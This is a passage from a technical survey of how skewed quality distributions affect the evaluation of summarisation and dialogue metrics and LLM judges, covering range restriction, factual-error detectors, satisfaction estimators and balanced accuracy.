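ROUGE-1 was hardly better than chance for the decisions that researchers most often make. BERTScore's agreement with human ratings also fell, from 0.77 over all SummEval pairs to 0.42 over the 20% of pairs whose BERTScores were closest.

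The tau of 0.08 is based on only about 24 pairs of systems, the 20% of the 120 pairs among SummEval's 16 systems that are within 0.5 points. It means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of those 24 pairs correctly. Even if the pairs were independent, the true share of correctly ordered pairs could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that the human ratings may be too noisy to separate such similar systems.

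Any metric should do worse on these pairs, because the researchers chose ones that the metric scores as nearly equal. Range restriction causes this drop, so it doesn't show that ROUGE is less accurate for good systems than for bad ones. Still, it means that a correlation over all systems is weak evidence about whether a gain of half a point is real.

Their other proposal makes the estimates more precise without any new human ratings. Researchers usually compute a metric's system averages on only the 100 or so articles that people have judged, though the metric could score all 11,490 test articles. Using all of them cut the variance of the system scores by about 99%. The confidence intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. They had been very wide, running from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2 on SummEval. The human rankings are still noisy, since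 rankings based on two random samples of 100 judged articles correlate with a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

### Summaries by large language models

The systems in SummEval and REALSumm are older than today's language models. *References Matter* (2025) describes tests of four newer models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Three master's students rated these models' summaries of 48 documents on SummEval's four criteria. The documents came from GUMSum, a collection covering 12 genres.

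| Range of system averages, 1 to 5 | SummEval, 17 older versions | GUMSum, four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.28 to 4.18 | 4.42 to 4.75 |
| Consistency | 3.27 to 4.99 | 4.14 to 4.61 |
| Fluency | 3.65 to 4.94 | 4.68 to 4.82 |
| Relevance | 3.15 to 4.27 | 4.07 to 4.26 |

Correlations between metrics and ratings of single summaries were weak on SummEval and weaker on GUMSum. Adding references raised the correlations on SummEval but left those on GUMSum unchanged or slightly lower. The researchers link the weaker correlations on GUMSum to its better summaries. The narrow range of ratings would produce the same result, and so might differences in genre, raters and length, since GUMSum summaries are one sentence long. The researchers also used language models to summarise the SummEval articles, but nobody rated those summaries. Rating them alongside the older summaries of the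 same articles would have helped to separate these causes.

Good outputs can also be better than the references. On GUMSum, the students rated most of the models higher than the human-written summaries on coherence and fluency. In SummEval, the experts rated the original CNN/DailyMail references below 14 of the 17 system versions on consistency, partly because the references contain links and teasers for other stories. When a system writes a better summary than the reference, a metric that rewards similarity to the reference can penalise the improvement.

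The choice of reference can change which system ranks first. *References Matter* repeatedly picked one reference per document at random, ranked the systems each time and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. On SummEval, with the four language models added to the 16 older systems, the average tau between rankings was 0.38 for BLEU, 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT.

Rankings of only the four language models were sometimes much less stable. The table compares GUMSum with DUC 2004, a set of 489 news documents with summaries of at most 75 characters. The gap is the difference in points, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the highest- and lowest-scoring models when the metric uses all the references.

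| | GUMSum: gap | GUMSum: tau between rankings | DUC 2004: gap | DUC 2004: tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 8.2 | 0.97 |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 3.7 | 0.86 | 10.9 | 0.88 |

For each metric, the rankings are more stable where the gap is larger. When two models differ by a tenth of a point on BERTScore, swapping one reference for another easily reverses their order. The researchers suggest that the DUC rankings are stable because the summaries are so short, but the larger gaps explain this at least as well, and averaging over ten times as many documents would also make them more stable. Language models do not in themselves make rankings unstable. On the SummEval articles, which have 11 human-written references each, ROUGE ranked the four models about as consistently as it ranked the 16 older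 systems.

### Factual errors

A summary is factually consistent if the article supports everything in it. Better summarisers make fewer errors, so a test set of their summaries contains fewer inconsistent ones for a detector to find. Because of this imbalance, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. A detector that labels every summary consistent scores 50% on this measure.

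The AggreFact benchmark combines nine existing datasets and divides the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. "Old" systems predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. "Early" systems are first-generation Transformers, and "recent" ones are models such as BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which are now old too. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries come from old systems. XSum, a second news collection, has summaries that paraphrase more and contain more errors.

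| Balanced accuracy, % | CNN/DailyMail: old | Early | Recent | XSum: old | Early | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |

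QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. SummaC-Conv estimates whether sentences in the article imply each sentence in the summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the average balanced accuracy of the nine detectors that Tang and colleagues studied falls from 73% on old systems to 60% on recent ones. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common errors are, so their growing rarity can't by itself explain the drop. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the kind of error, because old systems made obvious mistakes, such as repetition, and newer systems make subtler ones. There is no such decline on XSum, where three of the five detectors in the table do better on recent systems than on old ones.

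The mix of systems also affected which detector ranked first. On the old CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval ranked first and QuestEval last. On recent summaries alone, with a single threshold for each detector, QuestEval ranked first with 70.2%, though its lead over the other trained detectors was not significant. On a benchmark that pools all the summaries, detectors score well mostly by finding errors that newer systems no longer make.

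Rare errors can make even balanced accuracy unreliable. One part of AggreFact has only 34 test summaries from recent systems, and the nine detectors' scores on it range from 18% to 97%. Every score is a multiple of 1/34, and five are far below 50%. This would happen if all 34 summaries were labelled error-free, because balanced accuracy would then be just the share of summaries that the detector passes. Leaving this part out raises QAFactEval's score on recent CNN/DailyMail summaries from 61.6% to 63.5%, so the overall drop remains.

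*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoided the shortage of errors by selecting difficult cases. It started with summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept groups in which five popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators marked the errors in the final 660 summaries. On average, about two thirds of each model's summaries had an unwanted or questionable error. The 12 detectors tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, so none did much better than guessing.

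The way the researchers chose the summaries pushes these figures towards 50%. If two detectors give opposite answers on every summary, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies add up to 100%. Three detectors not used in the selection did no better, at 51% to 55%, perhaps because they make similar mistakes. Bao and colleagues warn that the results hold only for difficult summaries.

A better prompting method recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that FaithJudge, a method of prompting an LLM judge, achieved balanced accuracies on FaithBench from 60.8% with Llama 3.1 8B to 84.0% with o3-mini. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, compared with 56.3% for the plain prompt that Bao and colleagues used. Stronger judges have come out since.

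### Two panels, one judge

A judge's correlation with human ratings of the same summaries can depend almost entirely on who rated them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen 2.5 models rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries and compared their scores with those of each panel of human raters separately. The table shows Pearson correlations for the largest model.

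| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and the three experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and the five crowd workers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowd worker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

From the smallest judge model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd's ratings stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

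A difference in the spread of the two panels' ratings can't explain this. Both panels rated the same summaries, so the range of real quality was identical. The crowd may have used less of the scale. In the five examples that Fabbri and colleagues print, the crowd averages lie between 2.8 and 4.4 and the expert averages between 1.7 and 5.0. But compressing all the ratings by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. A narrower spread lowers it only if noise makes up more of the variation. For noise alone to cut the judge's correlation from 0.55 to 0.04, the reliability of the crowd's average rating would have to be below 0.01, and Narayanan measured it at about 0.83. Skew doesn't explain it either, because the judge's highest correlation is with the experts' consistency ratings, which are heavily skewed.

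The crowd workers agreed with one another about something the experts weren't rating. The system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance, compared with 6% expected by chance, and Narayanan concludes that crowd ratings vary mainly by article. But if 83% of the variance is shared among the workers, about two thirds of the total is shared but explained by neither system nor article. That part depends on the individual summary, yet it is almost unrelated to the summary's length or to the experts' opinion of it.

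Narayanan doesn't identify the cause but looks for it in how the researchers collected the ratings. The experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71, while the crowd workers had only one round. A mix-up in the data could produce the same pattern. If someone had matched the crowd's scores to the right article but the wrong system's summary, the workers would still agree with one another and differences between articles would remain, but differences between systems would disappear. There is no direct evidence of this. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published agreement figures, but they would do so even if the summaries were mixed up.

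Most datasets don't allow a check like this. Of the 13 resources for validating judges that Narayanan examined, only SummEval supports the full check on individual outputs. The two DICES datasets have separate ratings of the same outputs from different groups of people, so a researcher could compare a judge with each group. But one model wrote all the outputs, so the ratings can't show whether a group distinguishes between systems. The WMT translation ratings allow a comparison of panels only for whole systems. Eight of the other resources don't have two identifiable panels, so they can't show how much a judge's correlation would change with a different panel.

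## What does skew do to the evaluation of dialogue systems?

A reply in a conversation is much less constrained than a summary, which has to stick to its article. If one friend suggests seeing a film, the other can agree and name one, or refuse and propose something more active. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that two good replies may share no words, in which case BLEU gives one a score at or near zero when the other is the reference. Whole conversations are even harder to evaluate, because their quality depends on properties that build up over several turns, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026).

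Dialogue ratings are also partly a matter of taste, and they can be skewed in an unusual way. For systems that book hotels and restaurants, most user satisfaction ratings are neutral. In chat research, metrics failed in one of the best-known early tests even though it used an even mix of good and bad replies.

### Chat replies of every quality

Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. Each conversation had five candidate replies: a random one from elsewhere in the data, one found by keyword matching (TF-IDF), one found by a neural network (the Dual Encoder), one written by another neural network (HRED) and one written by a person. The researchers chose these sources because they cover the range of quality almost evenly. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5, and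 the Twitter replies averaged about 2.6.

| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Neither skew nor rater noise can explain these results, since the ratings were spread out and the two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly. Even the 0.36 correlation depends partly on punctuation and common words such as "the", and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed them.

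The kind of bad reply probably matters more. People wrote four of the five candidates, including the random one, so a bad reply was usually a well-formed sentence in the wrong conversation. Bad replies shared few words with the reference, but most good replies did too.

### A metric trained on ratings

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, tried training a metric, ADEM, on human ratings. They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations from the same sources as before, without the random one, so that the ratings would span the full range of quality. ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply into vectors $a$, $b$ and $h$, and calculates

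$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(a \cdot Mh + b \cdot Nh - \alpha\right)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the scores close to the ratings, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the initial scores between 1 and 5. A reply scores high if, after these adjustments, its vector resembles those of the conversation and the reference.

On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE, the best of the overlap metrics. When averaged by source, ADEM's scores and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.95, but there were only four sources.

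The researchers also retrained ADEM four times, leaving out one source each time. These versions' correlation with human ratings averaged 0.37 over the whole test set but only 0.13 on replies from the source left out. Replies from one source differ less in quality than replies from four, which lowers the correlation. But this could produce the whole drop only if ratings within a source had a third of the overall standard deviation. Differences between sources would then explain about nine tenths of the variation in single ratings, which is hard to believe when the raters agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.63). ADEM was probably better at telling types of reply apart than at judging replies of a type it hadn't seen.

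Lowe and colleagues noticed that ADEM's scores stayed too close to the average, which they attributed to training with squared error. In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues measured this effect on Twitter conversations, using only good replies, which human raters had given an average of 4 or more. They then altered the replies in various ways and had people rate 150 examples for some of the alterations.

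| Reply | ADEM's average score | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | 4 or more for every reply |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 4.83 |
| 25 most common words removed | 2.80 | 4.6 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | |
| Previous conversation repeated as the reply | 3.03 | |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | |

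ADEM's scores for the original replies were low, with a standard deviation of just 0.34. Its scores for the altered replies prove that it ranks replies badly, which a low, narrow range alone would not. The reversed reply outscored the original in 49% of cases and the jumbled one in 47%, so ADEM was no better than chance at telling a real sentence from a scrambled one. Skew can't explain this, because each comparison pairs one good reply with one bad one. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the original in 87% of cases. Sai and colleagues also searched a large collection of tweets for replies that ADEM scored highly, and people rated those replies 1.9 on average.

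Part of the explanation may be that most of ADEM's training replies came from people, so few were scrambled sentences with low ratings. The training set covered every level of quality but few kinds of fault. Sai and colleagues instead blame the formula, arguing that multiplying vectors makes them cluster, which narrows the range of scores. But training could widen the range again by enlarging $M$ and $N$, so the squared-error penalty is a more likely cause.

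### The same metrics on different systems' replies

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) ran 23 metrics on ten datasets and compared the results with the systems that had written the replies. The table shows three metrics on the six datasets that have references. DEB, a language model trained to pick out relevant replies, doesn't use a reference.

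| Spearman correlation, single replies | Systems that wrote the replies | METEOR | BERTScore | DEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | Transformers | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| USR-PersonaChat | Transformer, LSTM, memory network | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| DSTC6 | LSTM-based systems | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | DialoGPT, Transformer, two retrieval systems | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | Transformer, one retrieval system | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
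| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | Transformer, one retrieval system | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Yeh and colleagues think the three GRADE datasets have the better replies. They suggest that overlap metrics can detect a weak system's irrelevant words but can't judge replies that require an understanding of the conversation. A narrower range of quality can't fully explain the overlap metrics' lower correlations, because it would have lowered DEB's correlations too, and those mostly rose.

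Their explanation fits the results only loosely, though. DialoGPT, the strongest generator in the table, appears only in GRADE-ConvAI2, yet METEOR did better there than on the other two GRADE datasets. The datasets also differ in topic and in the length of the conversation before each reply, which averages 236 words in USR-TopicalChat and fewer than 30 in the GRADE datasets.

Correlations with human ratings varied most across datasets without references. The metric USR had a correlation of 0.64 on a dataset that mixes replies from an LSTM network with replies by people, but 0.12 on FED, which contains conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku. DEB's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.19. Telling a weak generator from a person is easy, which may explain some of the drop, but FED's conversations are also about seven times as long, and many metrics struggled with long conversations.

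*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) compares 1,750 systems and finds lower correlations among the top systems than among all of them, as range restriction would predict. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that researchers may unintentionally tune metrics to their own test data, and recommends datasets with many more systems and topics.

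### User satisfaction when almost nobody complains

Task-oriented dialogue systems help people do things such as book a train. Companies want to know when users are unhappy, so researchers train programs to estimate satisfaction after each of the system's turns. Annotators rated satisfaction from 1 to 5 for two standard test collections, MultiWOZ and SGD. A rating of 3 makes up 89% of the 12,553 ratings in MultiWOZ and 83% of the 13,833 in SGD. Only 6% in each are a 1 or 2. With so many ties, a metric that gives every MultiWOZ turn a different score can reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.55 with the ratings.

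Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, reduced the ratings to two labels, counting 1 and 2 as dissatisfied and everything else as satisfied. On that basis, an estimator that always answers "satisfied" is right on 95% of the MultiWOZ test set. Collecting more unhappy users would have been expensive, so the researchers generated them:

1. GPT-4 read each test dialogue and rewrote the system's last line to reverse the user's satisfaction. The prompt defined a dissatisfying line as one that fails to understand or fulfil the request. In one of the prompt's examples, a system that had confirmed there was bike parking at the station instead apologises that it has no information.
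2. Two annotators labelled the new dialogues, mixed in with real ones, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 on MultiWOZ and 0.86 on SGD.
3. The researchers kept only the dialogues whose label had really flipped, which was 64% on MultiWOZ and 80% on SGD.

GPT-4 was much better at making a good line bad than at fixing a bad one, with success rates of 86% and 14.5% respectively on SGD. Adding the generated dialogues to the originals raised the share of dissatisfied users from 5% to 40% on MultiWOZ and from 8% to 48% on SGD.

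The researchers tested four estimators. BERT, a general-purpose language model, and ASAP, which models how satisfaction develops from turn to turn, were trained on thousands of dialogues, most with satisfied users. Zephyr and Mistral, two small open-weight chat models, were given only a short prompt with a definition and examples. The table shows accuracy and macro F1. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the scores for the two labels, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

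| % | MultiWOZ accuracy: original | Balanced | MultiWOZ F1: original | Balanced | SGD F1: original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| ASAP | 95.0 | 59.6 | 72.1 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 39.8 |
| Zephyr | 73.8 | 79.7 | 48.2 | 79.5 | 52.5 | 84.1 |
| Mistral | 80.1 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 53.6 | 80.6 |

ASAP's F1 fell the most, by 30 points on MultiWOZ and 27 on SGD. BERT's accuracy fell by about 36 points on MultiWOZ, but its scores there are exactly those of a program that always answers "satisfied". BERT had the highest accuracy on the original test set even though it identified no dissatisfied users. Repeating the dissatisfied training examples 10 or 20 times made little difference to either model.

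Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that the trained estimators are fragile because their training data were so skewed, and that prompted language models are more robust.

### Were the generated dialogues a fair test?

Changing the mix of labels changes accuracy and F1, but not the share of dissatisfied users that an estimator identifies, as long as the new dissatisfied users resemble the old ones. That share, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, changed greatly.

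| Dissatisfied users found | MultiWOZ: real (40) | Generated (524) | SGD: real (76) | Generated (731) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| ASAP | 48% | 3% | 29% | 4% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 89% | 14% | 83% |
| Mistral | 30% | 82% | 13% | 73% |

ASAP found about half of the real unhappy users on MultiWOZ but almost none of the generated ones. The two prompted models found far more of the generated ones. So the generated dialogues test the models differently from the real ones, and the new balance of labels explains only part of the change in scores.

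Balanced accuracy weights both labels equally, which removes the effect of the label mix without any new data. On the original MultiWOZ dialogues, it is 72% for ASAP, 57% for Zephyr, 56% for Mistral and 50% for BERT. ASAP also leads on SGD, with 63% against 53% for both prompted models. ASAP would probably still have scored highest if the researchers had balanced the test sets with more real complaints, although this is based on only 40 and 76 real complaints.

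Several features of the design favour the prompted models. The instructions for Zephyr and Mistral define dissatisfaction in nearly the same words as the instructions GPT-4 followed to write the bad lines. The annotators' filter removed rewrites that hadn't clearly failed, leaving the more obvious cases. And on the balanced MultiWOZ set, GPT-4 wrote the last line in 93% of the dissatisfied dialogues but only 2% of the satisfied ones, so an estimator could do well just by detecting GPT-4's style. There is no evidence that Zephyr or Mistral did this. Having GPT-4 also rewrite good lines as other good lines could have tested for it.

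The design also puts ASAP at a disadvantage, because ASAP uses the course of the conversation. When a generated user is dissatisfied, everything before the last line comes from a conversation that was going well. If ASAP relies mainly on the earlier turns, it will classify that user as satisfied whatever the system says last. That would also explain why it identified only 9 of the 19 generated satisfied users on MultiWOZ, whose conversations had been going badly, but 97% of the real ones.

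A company that wants to catch sudden failures in smooth conversations still can't rely on an estimator that misses 97% of them. The experiment is good evidence that BERT and ASAP give too little weight to the system's last line, and weaker evidence that prompted models would find more unhappy customers in practice.

### Benchmarks built from outdated chatbots

Balancing a test set also helps only if its bad examples contain the faults of current systems. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) found that most dialogue benchmarks consist of replies from old systems such as LSTM networks, and that all of them ask raters about fluency and relevance. *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) compared the faults in 100 GPT-3.5 dialogues with an earlier study's figures for pre-2022 chatbots.

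| Share with each fault | GPT-3.5 | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 71% | 47% |
| Irrelevant | 0% | 48% |
| Lacks common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Incoherent or contradictory | 14% | 15% |
| Repetitive | 8% | 7% |
| Not fluent | 0% | 1% |

A metric that detects irrelevant replies would look excellent on the older chatbots and have nothing to find in the GPT-3.5 dialogues.

In the benchmarking paper, three members of the researchers' lab rated 100 GPT-3.5 dialogues, and LLM judges rated the same ones. All 100 were fluent, so the judges' accuracy of 97% to 100% on fluency is little evidence that they can detect disfluent dialogues. Twelve were incoherent. GPT-4 caught two of these and wrongly flagged four coherent ones, and its correlation with the human labels was 0.17. GPT-3.5 flagged only one dialogue, correctly, and its correlation was 0.27. Skew accounts for little of GPT-4's low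 correlation, which would have risen only to 0.20 if half the dialogues had been incoherent and GPT-4 had made errors at the same rates.

Skew might explain more of the results for overall quality. The best judge's correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 reported for the same prompting method on FED. Range restriction would produce that drop if the ratings of the GPT-3.5 dialogues had about 40% of the spread of FED's ratings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse the judges are on newer chatbots.

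GPT-4 did much better in *Soda-Eval*, where it listed the faults in single replies before rating them. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.73, close to the 0.75 between individual raters and their group's average. Single replies may be easier to score than whole dialogues, and listing the faults first may also help. When the raters then saw GPT-4's list, most of the changes they made to their ratings were downward. Either they had missed faults in fluent text or the list swayed them.

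### Judging dialogue that is nearly all fluent

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, built a test set from newer chatbots. Language models played the users and eight open-weight models played the chatbots, producing more than 35,000 usable dialogues in six languages. Even the most common fault was rare among the best chatbots, and one of them gave false information in 2.7% of its dialogues. The researchers therefore selected 100 dialogues per language, aiming for equal numbers with each fault and with none, and had professionals annotate them. The best language-model judges still failed to detect a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance reliably. Skew can't be the main reason, because the set was balanced. However, GPT-4.1 chose which dialogues seemed faulty, so the set may underrepresent faults that it tends to miss.

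The same paper shows how skew affects agreement between human raters. When raters judged how human the simulated users sounded, 98% of the dialogues got a 4 or 5, even counting the lower of two ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.26.

Results from 2026 vary widely. In *StoryMI* (2026), LLM judges' scores for generated therapy conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. Human raters agreed well with each other on adherence (kappa 0.79), so noisy ratings don't explain the low correlation there. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations for Claude Opus 4.5 of 0.34 on a reply's intention, 0.35 on its style, and above 0.5 on its meaning and completeness. That test had only 50 samples, so the true correlation for intention could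 be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

Other tests found closer agreement. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated 360 conversations with coding assistants on a three-point scale, and their weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and LLM ratings on every criterion. The tests used different tasks, scales and coefficients, and without the spread of the human ratings in each one, we can't tell whether agreement varies because of the judges or only because of the dialogues.

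## How should metrics be compared when most outputs are good?

When most outputs in a test set are good, a researcher can change which outputs are included, change the statistic, or compare the metric with a human rater instead of with a perfect score. The researcher can also keep rating outputs by hand and use the metric only to reduce how many ratings are needed. These approaches measure different things, so two of them can rank the same metrics differently.

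### Changing the sample

The simplest remedy is to add bad outputs. Researchers can take them from older systems, damage good outputs on purpose, or have a language model write failures, as in the generated dialogues with dissatisfied users. The wider range of quality raises the correlation with human ratings for any metric that can detect the added faults. But current systems may not have those faults, which is also a problem with the benchmarks built from outdated chatbots.

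Real failures of the current system are better, but they are expensive to find because, as Collot and colleagues point out, nobody knows which outputs are bad until someone has labelled them. Throwing away good outputs to balance the set wastes labels already paid for, and duplicating the bad ones distorts the data.

Harder inputs make systems fail without tampering. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, note that two translation systems may look equally good on easy sentences and differ on hard ones. The 2025 WMT contest used harder inputs and a finer rating scale, and had far fewer tied pairs than the year before. However, the result applies to hard inputs, and a metric's ranking may differ on ordinary ones. Researchers also shouldn't pick the inputs with a metric they are testing, since that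 affects its score.

A third way is to sample evenly across quality levels and then weight the results to match the natural mix. Suppose a system's outputs are 4% bad, 48% good and 48% excellent. Metric A is good at detecting bad outputs, and metric B is better at telling good from excellent. The table shows how often each correctly ranks two outputs of different quality.

| Pairs in the right order | Metric A | Metric B |
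|---|---|---|
| Bad output against a better one | 95% | 65% |
| Good output against an excellent one | 55% | 70% |
| All pairs, natural sample (4 bad, 48 good, 48 excellent) | 61% | 69% |
| All pairs, balanced sample (33 of each) | 82% | 67% |

Metric B does better on the natural sample because only 14% of the pairs there include a bad output. In the balanced sample two thirds do, and metric A does better. The balanced sample tests whether a metric can tell good outputs from bad, which matters to someone building a filter. Someone choosing between two strong candidates needs to know whether the metric will help on the outputs the system produces now, and the natural sample measures that.

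The balanced sample can be used to answer both questions. Each output gets a weight equal to its category's natural share divided by that category's share of the sample, which is 0.12 for a bad output and 1.44 for the others. Weighting each pair by the product of its two outputs' weights brings metric A back to 61% and metric B to 69%. With the balanced sample, the first row of the table is based on 33 bad outputs instead of four, but the estimates for the natural mix are somewhat less precise. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, the 99 outputs give about as much precision as 71 chosen at random.

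To sample this way, researchers need a rough idea of each output's quality, perhaps from one quick rating. They should then collect new ratings for the test itself. Some outputs land in the bad group only because the first rater misjudged them, and reusing that rating would treat the mistake as correct.

### Changing the statistic

The mix of good and bad outputs matters less if researchers report results separately for each quality level. They can divide the human rating scale into bins of equal width, such as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and report the metric's average score, spread and average error in each. Range restriction would still affect a correlation computed within each bin.

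Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, grouped the SummEval news summaries by the median of three expert ratings and plotted, for each group, how often the experts and an LLM judge used each point on the scale. On coherence, the judge Mistral Large had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 with the experts, a middling figure that could have many explanations. The chart showed that Mistral Large never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

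Elangovan and colleagues also reduced the chart to one number. For each group, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the judge's distribution of ratings was from the experts'. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no rating in common. They then averaged the groups' divergences, weighting each by its number of outputs. This weighting brings back the skew, since a group with 90% of the outputs gets 90% of the weight, so the separate figures for each group are more useful when most outputs are good. The average can also hide large errors on single outputs, as they acknowledge, because the divergence pools all the ratings in a group.

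Researchers who need one figure that doesn't depend on the mix can use the area under the ROC curve. It requires a graded score, though, and many LLM judges answer only yes or no. For these, Collot and colleagues argued in December 2025 for balanced accuracy. Their argument starts from what such judges are for, which is often to estimate how frequently different models break a rule. Let $x$ be a model's true violation rate, $h$ the share of violations the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. The judge reports a rate of

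$$y = hx + f(1-x)$$

If two models' true rates differ by $\Delta x$, the reported rates differ by

$$\Delta y = (h-f)\,\Delta x$$

The factor $h-f$ is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and the more cautious Judge B has 0.49, so a true gap of 10 points between two models shows up as 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B.

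Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 contests in which three judges with random error rates ranked five models. In 75% of them, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation probably exaggerates these differences because it drew both error rates evenly from 0 to 1. Half of its judges therefore flagged harmless outputs more often than violations, and few real judges are that bad.

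The argument also leaves out noise. False alarms raise the reported rate for every model and make it vary more from sample to sample, which can cancel the advantage of a larger J. We can use the two judges' error rates to calculate how many outputs each needs to tell two models apart with the same confidence. If the models break the rule in 20% and 30% of outputs, Judge A needs about 16% fewer outputs than Judge B. At 5% and 10%, the two judges need the same number. At 1% and 2%, Judge B needs about 9% fewer, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

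The case against balanced accuracy is stronger when one kind of error is worse than the other. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. Judge A is therefore the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise Judge B is. Balanced accuracy instead treats a missed violation as about 11 times as bad, because the test set had 917 harmless outputs and 83 violations. Collot and colleagues accept that a safety team may care mainly about one kind of error, and advise looking at the separate error rates as well. They also warn that all of this assumes a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, which fails if it favours outputs from models related to itself.

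### Comparing like with like

A pooled correlation also rewards a metric for telling easy inputs from hard ones, so per-input correlation is more useful to a developer whose program picks the best of several candidates for the same input. Per-input correlation requires outputs from several systems for every input, and if those outputs are all good, each input has only a few ratings, which fall in a narrow range and include many ties.

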